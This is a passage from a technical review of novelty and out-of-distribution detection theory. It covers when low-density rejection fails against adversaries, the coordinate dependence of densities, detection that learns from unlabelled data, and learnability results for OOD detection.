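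Larger networks trained on more varied data keep more differences. But Li and colleagues found that even for one of the largest image networks they tested, a classifier trained on the features of both normal and foreign images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might separate the same features better, so their description of this error as irreducible is too strong. The practical detectors, which had no foreign examples to learn from, did even worse.

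The evidence on an extra class for foreign inputs is more mixed. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The street-scene detectors did better on kinds of object missing from their training, but they had 70 other kinds to learn from and started from networks already trained on large image collections. An extra class can therefore work well when the designer knows roughly what foreign inputs will look like, but low-density rejection was meant to work without that knowledge.

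## When low density is the wrong thing to reject

The argument for low-density rejection has three premises: foreign inputs fall where normal inputs are rare, density does not depend on how the designer records the data, and the designer has no better information about foreign inputs. Each premise can be false even when the designer has estimated the level set perfectly.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

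El-Yaniv and Nisenson examine the first premise in a game with a finite number of possible events, such as the typing patterns that a login monitor can tell apart. The learner knows the exact probability of every event under the target distribution P, so there is no estimation error. The learner chooses which events to reject, within the tolerance δ. An adversary who knows P and the rejection rule then chooses the attack distribution Q to get as many attacks accepted as possible.

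They compare the learner to an investor with a budget of δ. Rejecting an event uses up its probability under P and gains its probability under Q, so the best events to reject are those with the highest ratio of Q to P. A learner that knew Q would reject events in decreasing order of that ratio. Low-density rejection starts with the events least probable under P, regardless of their probability under Q.

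Rejecting the least probable event can be the wrong choice. In their counterexample, three events have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 under P, and the tolerance is 10%, so the learner can reject the first event or the second, but not both. If the attack probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, rejecting the first event catches 1% of attacks and rejecting the second catches 2%. Both rules are poor because most attacks use the third event, which is too common under P to reject. But rejecting the second event is better for any Q that gives it more probability than the first. If every attack uses the second event, a learner that rejects the first catches none of them.

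El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that an intruder who imitates legitimate users may use common events more often than the users do. Suppose an owner's most common typing pattern accounts for 4% of genuine logins, and an intruder always imitates it. If the system may reject up to 5% of genuine logins, it can stop every attack by rejecting that one pattern. A low-density rule would stop none of the attacks, because it rejects rare patterns instead.

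### When low-density rejection is the best fixed rule

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that low-density rejection is the best fixed rule (one that always treats the same event in the same way) if the adversary is free enough to shift attacks to rare events. Specifically, whenever two events have different probabilities under P and an available attack uses the more common one more often than the rarer one, the adversary must have another attack that favours the rarer one by at least as much and is identical on all other events. If two events are equally probable under P, the adversary must be able to swap their attack probabilities.

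The counterexample breaks this condition because the adversary has only one attack. If the adversary could also use the attack probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, rejecting the second event would guarantee catching only 1% of attacks, no more than rejecting the first. For continuous data, the condition compares two regions that hold the same share of normal inputs. It requires that whenever one attack puts more probability on the smaller region, the adversary has another that puts more on the larger, sparser region, by at least as much.

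The first premise can therefore be weakened. The adversary must be able to send attacks to rare events, but doesn't have to do so. However, the theorem concerns the guaranteed miss rate, which can be very high. An adversary who can choose any distribution meets the weaker condition and can force a 100% miss rate on every fixed rule, because the rule has to accept at least one event and the adversary can use only that event. Low-density rejection is then the best fixed rule only in the sense that it ties with all the others.

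Some designers instead limit the miss rate and then minimize false alarms. A government might do this for a biometric passport gate, where a miss is an impostor let through. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the same rules are optimal for this version of the problem when the number of events is finite, apart from degenerate cases. The designer still has to specify which attacks are possible.

### Rejecting at random

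The learner can do slightly better against an unrestricted adversary by rejecting every possible normal event with the same probability δ. Whichever of these events the adversary picks, the learner misses a fraction 1−δ of attacks, or 95% for a tolerance of 5%. No rule can guarantee a lower miss rate, because the adversary could copy P exactly, and any rule would then reject attacks and normal inputs at the same rate.

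A useful guarantee needs a limit on the adversary. El-Yaniv and Nisenson require Q to differ from P by a minimum amount, measured for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = sum over all events of q × log₂(q/p),

where q and p are an event's probabilities under Q and P. The divergence is large when attacks often use events that are rare among normal inputs, so the requirement suits an intruder who cannot observe the legitimate user. Swapping P and Q in the formula would make the requirement useless. The swapped divergence becomes enormous whenever Q gives almost no probability to some normal event, so the adversary could satisfy it while sending nearly every attack to the most common event.

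Low-density rejection is the best fixed rule under this requirement, but a randomised rule can do much better. Suppose that ten rare events each have a probability of 1% and one common event has 90%. The tolerated false-positive rate is 5%, and the required divergence is so large that attacks can use only rare events. A fixed rule can reject only five rare events, so the adversary uses one of the other five and always gets through. A rule that rejects each of the ten with probability one half has the same false-positive rate, but the adversary gets through only half the time, whichever rare event it uses.

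El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the best fixed and randomised rules on random target distributions with 50 events and a tolerance of 5%. Randomised rules had significantly lower miss rates until the required divergence became large. Neither kind worked well when the divergence was small.

Requiring a large divergence may not help the learner. In one of their examples, sixteen events have a probability of 5% each and one has 20%, with a tolerance of 20% and a required divergence of 3 bits. This requirement stops an adversary from always using the most common event, which would give a divergence of only 2.3 bits. The best randomised rule still misses 80% of attacks, the same as rejecting every event with probability 20%.

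The designer can find the best randomised rule by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. The rule never needs to reject a common event more often than a rarer one, so the density ranking is still useful. A designer could use the classifier's scores to set rejection probabilities that fall gradually as the score rises, though the convergence theorem for the grid method covers only a fixed cutoff. Randomising works best when attempts are limited. If a rule misses 50% of attacks and makes a new random choice each time, an intruder who keeps trying needs two attempts on average to get through.

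### Density changes with the coordinates

The second premise fails for the earlier example, in which normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. Recording x² or x⁴ instead of x loses no information, because each recorded value corresponds to exactly one x. But it stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others, which changes the probability per unit of length. If the designer records an increasing function f(x), the density at the recorded value is p(x)/f′(x), where the slope f′(x) is the amount of stretching near x.

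| Recorded value | Density at x | Inputs that a 5% rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | x below 0.224 |
| x² | 1 | None, because all inputs tie |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | x above 0.975 |

Recording x⁴ instead of x makes the rule reject the opposite end of the range. In each case, the rule correctly identifies exactly the lowest-density 5% in the coordinate used.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) turn this into a general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They argue that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector should classify an object the same way however the designer encodes it. A perfect image classifier meets this standard, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invertible change of format.

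They prove that density rankings can violate the principle to any degree. Suppose the density is positive throughout a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some invertible recoding makes the density at each point equal the score. The recoding only needs to stretch or squeeze one measurement.

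Some detectors transform the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, and treat the centre as normal. Le Lan and Dinh show that this isn't enough either. If each object has at least two measurements, then for any two points there is a recoding that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The recoding spreads the data evenly, rotates a small area so that the two points trade places, and then reverses the spreading. The rotation fades to nothing at the area's edge. A designer who knows only that the transformed data follow a bell curve therefore can't tell which objects ended up at its centre.

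They also give an example with ordinary colour values. Most pixels in an artificial image are nearly black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but their colours fill 1,000 times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. The dark grey has a tenth of that density. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density rule picks out the grey ones, which are almost indistinguishable from black.

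Le Lan and Dinh point out that cameras and image processing transform data for reasons unrelated to anomalies, so awkward coordinates can arise even though designers rarely tamper with inputs to mislead a density rule. A designer with a few measurements in meaningful units can at least ask whether equal distances matter equally, but that question is much harder to answer for pixels or neural network features.

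Recoding cannot move an input into or out of the support, the set of possible inputs. It can change only how possible inputs rank by density, but all of a low-density rule's permitted false rejections fall on those inputs. Le Lan and Dinh also doubt that supports cleanly separate real collections of images, since adding even the faintest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere.

### The ratio to a reference distribution

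Recoding does not change the ratio p/u if the designer recodes the reference distribution u along with the data. In the example, a uniform reference has density u(x) = 1, so the ratio is 2x. After the designer replaces x with x⁴, the real points have density 1/(2x²) and the reference has density 1/(4x³). Their ratio is still 2x, and the 5% rule still rejects x below 0.224.

A designer can preserve the ratio by generating the artificial outliers in the original coordinates and converting them together with the real points. Converting the real points first and then drawing new uniform outliers produces a different rule. The grid method draws its outliers after the conversion, because it samples them from equal-sized cells in whatever coordinates the designer gives it.

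Le Lan and Dinh consider ratio methods more promising than density alone for this reason, but note that the designer must guess how anomalies are distributed. Steinwart and colleagues' framework avoids the coordinate problem in the same way, but they warn that a rule that is right for the chosen reference may still miss most real attacks. With a fixed reference, the second premise therefore becomes a version of the first, namely that the reference puts outliers roughly where foreign inputs will fall.

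### Learning from unlabelled data

The third premise is often false once a system is in use, because the designer can collect its incoming inputs without labelling them. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows how to learn from such a collection when a share π of it is foreign. The designer trains a classifier to separate known normal inputs from unlabelled ones, and sets the cutoff so that the classifier rejects at most the tolerated share of normal inputs.

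Most of the unlabelled inputs may be normal, but this doesn't spoil the ranking. If q(x) is the density of foreign inputs, then

density of unlabelled inputs / p(x) = (1−π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

The left side rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. Ranking by q(x)/p(x) gives the lowest miss rate at any given false-positive rate, so the best rule for separating normal from unlabelled inputs is also the best for separating normal from foreign inputs. The designer doesn't need any labelled foreign inputs or the value of π, as long as π is above zero.

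The unlabelled inputs replace the artificial outliers, and the improvement can be large. In the earlier example, normal and foreign readings followed equally wide bell curves centred at 0 and 2, and the 5% low-density rule missed 48% of foreign readings. The best 5% rule rejects only readings above 1.64 and misses 36%. With enough unlabelled data, the classifier approaches that rule.

Unlabelled data can also reveal anomalies where normal inputs are most common. Suppose that normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that readings from a faulty sensor follow a narrower one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A low-density rule accepts practically all the faulty readings. The interval from −0.063 to 0.063 holds 5% of normal readings and 47% of faulty ones. Each reading in it looks normal by itself, but if 10% of the unlabelled readings are faulty, the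 interval holds 9.2% of the unlabelled data, nearly twice the share expected from normal readings alone. Rejecting readings in that interval catches 47% of the faults with a 5% false-positive rate.

Low-density rejection is optimal when foreign inputs are uniform over the support of the normal ones, and also when they follow any other distribution that meets the lenient condition. Blanchard and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe the rule as equivalent to assuming uniformity. They are right that it can perform arbitrarily badly when foreign inputs are far from uniform and overlap with normal ones.

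They tested both approaches on 18 two-class data sets, treating one class as normal and the other as foreign. Both detectors used kernel density estimates. The table gives AUROCs for six of the data sets, with different shares of foreign inputs in the unlabelled collection.

| Data set | Measurements | Low-density rule | Unlabelled, 50% foreign | Unlabelled, 10% foreign | Unlabelled, none foreign |
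|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 92.4% | 93.9% | 89.1% | 54.0% |
| Thyroid | 5 | 98.5% | 96.6% | 78.6% | 59.0% |
| Waveform | 21 | 76.1% | 95.8% | 80.1% | 48.7% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 25.6% | 92.6% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Splice | 60 | 41.5% | 93.5% | 63.0% | 52.3% |
| Web | 300 | 46.2% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 55.7% |

The low-density rule did worse than guessing on the last three data sets. Density estimates are unreliable with so many measurements, but random errors should push an AUROC towards 50%, not down to 25.6%. On ionosphere, the foreign class probably lies mostly where the estimated density of normal inputs is high. The foreign class makes up 64% of that data set, so it is a poor model of a rare fault, but it shows how badly the first premise can fail.

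Unlabelled data helped most when there were many measurements and many foreign inputs. With 10% foreign inputs, the smallest collections contained fewer than ten of them, and the low-density rule did better on the banana and thyroid datasets. The theory predicts this difficulty, because errors in separating normal from unlabelled inputs can grow by a factor of 1/π, where π is the fraction of foreign inputs in the collection. If that fraction is 1%, an excess error of 0.001 in that task can add 0.1 to the miss rate.

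If none of the unlabelled inputs are foreign, the classifier is comparing two samples from the same distribution and can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add uniform artificial outliers to the unlabelled collection. These make the classifier estimate a level set when the collection contains no foreign inputs, but are outweighed when it contains many. With no foreign inputs in the collection, adding as many artificial outliers as there were unlabelled inputs raised the AUROC from 54.0% to 91.9% on the banana dataset and from 59.0% to 85.2% on thyroid. With 10% foreign inputs, adding half as many gave the best average rank of the five methods they compared.

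Unlabelled data can prove that foreign inputs are present but not that they are absent. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence bound on π, the proportion of foreign inputs in the unlabelled data, that holds for every distribution. They also prove that no useful upper bound of this kind exists for continuous data, because foreign inputs might be so similar to normal ones that no sample of a given size would reveal them.

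The method also assumes that future foreign inputs will resemble those already collected, but an intruder can change tactics after the designer trains the classifier. If normal inputs have changed since the designer collected the normal sample, the classifier will learn that change too and may reject new but harmless inputs.

### What normal data alone can establish

A designer who has only normal data must assume something about foreign inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 conference paper on which assumptions are enough. They call a family of problems learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the best available rule at a rate that holds for every problem in the family. The family of all possible problems is not learnable by any model that can choose between at least two rules for accepting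 inputs.

One reason is that normal and foreign inputs overlap. With the bell curves around 0 and 2, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes rejects readings above 1 if half of all inputs are foreign, but above 2.10 if a tenth are. The actual share cannot be determined from normal data. Fixing a tolerance avoids this difficulty, because the best rule then does not depend on the share of foreign inputs.

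Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on that share either. Different foreign distributions require different rankings. If foreign readings centre on 2, the best detector treats higher readings as more suspicious, and if they centre on −2, it does the opposite. The normal data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which ranking to use. A low-density rule rejects readings at both ends, which is a compromise between the two rankings.

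Fang and colleagues prove that even when normal and foreign inputs don't overlap, the problem remains unlearnable for many ordinary models, including neural networks of fixed size applied to continuous inputs. When the normal data can come from only finitely many distributions, they show that the problem is learnable if and only if, for each of those distributions, a single rule is close to the best possible both on normal inputs and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere.

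They had also conjectured that detection would be learnable whenever some rule in a sufficiently simple class makes no mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a class in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. All foreign inputs can equal the excluded number, which a finite sample of normal inputs does not reveal. If a fraction α of inputs is foreign, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1−α) on every problem where normal and foreign inputs don't overlap. With 10% foreign inputs, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

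Detection becomes possible if every foreign input is farther than a known distance from the support of the normal ones. The designer can then accept all inputs within that distance of a training point. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and its false-positive rate goes to zero as data accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a single sample size can work for every such problem if the support also has a known maximum width. Without that limit, the rule still works with enough data, but how much it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

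Knowing the general shape of the support may not help. If the support is convex, the designer can safely accept everything inside the smallest convex region around the training points. But suppose that 99% of normal inputs lie on the edge of a disc and the rest are spread evenly inside it. For any finite sample, the smallest convex region is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it contains at most 1% of the target distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this method works with enough training points if normal inputs have a density, because the edge then has zero probability.

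They also prove that a density rule can work when foreign inputs fall outside the support and the normal density is smooth to a known degree. For example, if the density changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must be positive everywhere within 0.1 of a point with density 0.1, so no foreign input can be that close. Foreign inputs can only be near points of low density, and the designer can safely accept the denser regions. As data accumulate, the designer can lower the density cutoff towards zero, so the rule eventually rejects almost nothing inside the support. The result therefore supports using density to find the edge of the support, but not continuing to reject a fixed 5% of normal inputs as the amount of data grows.
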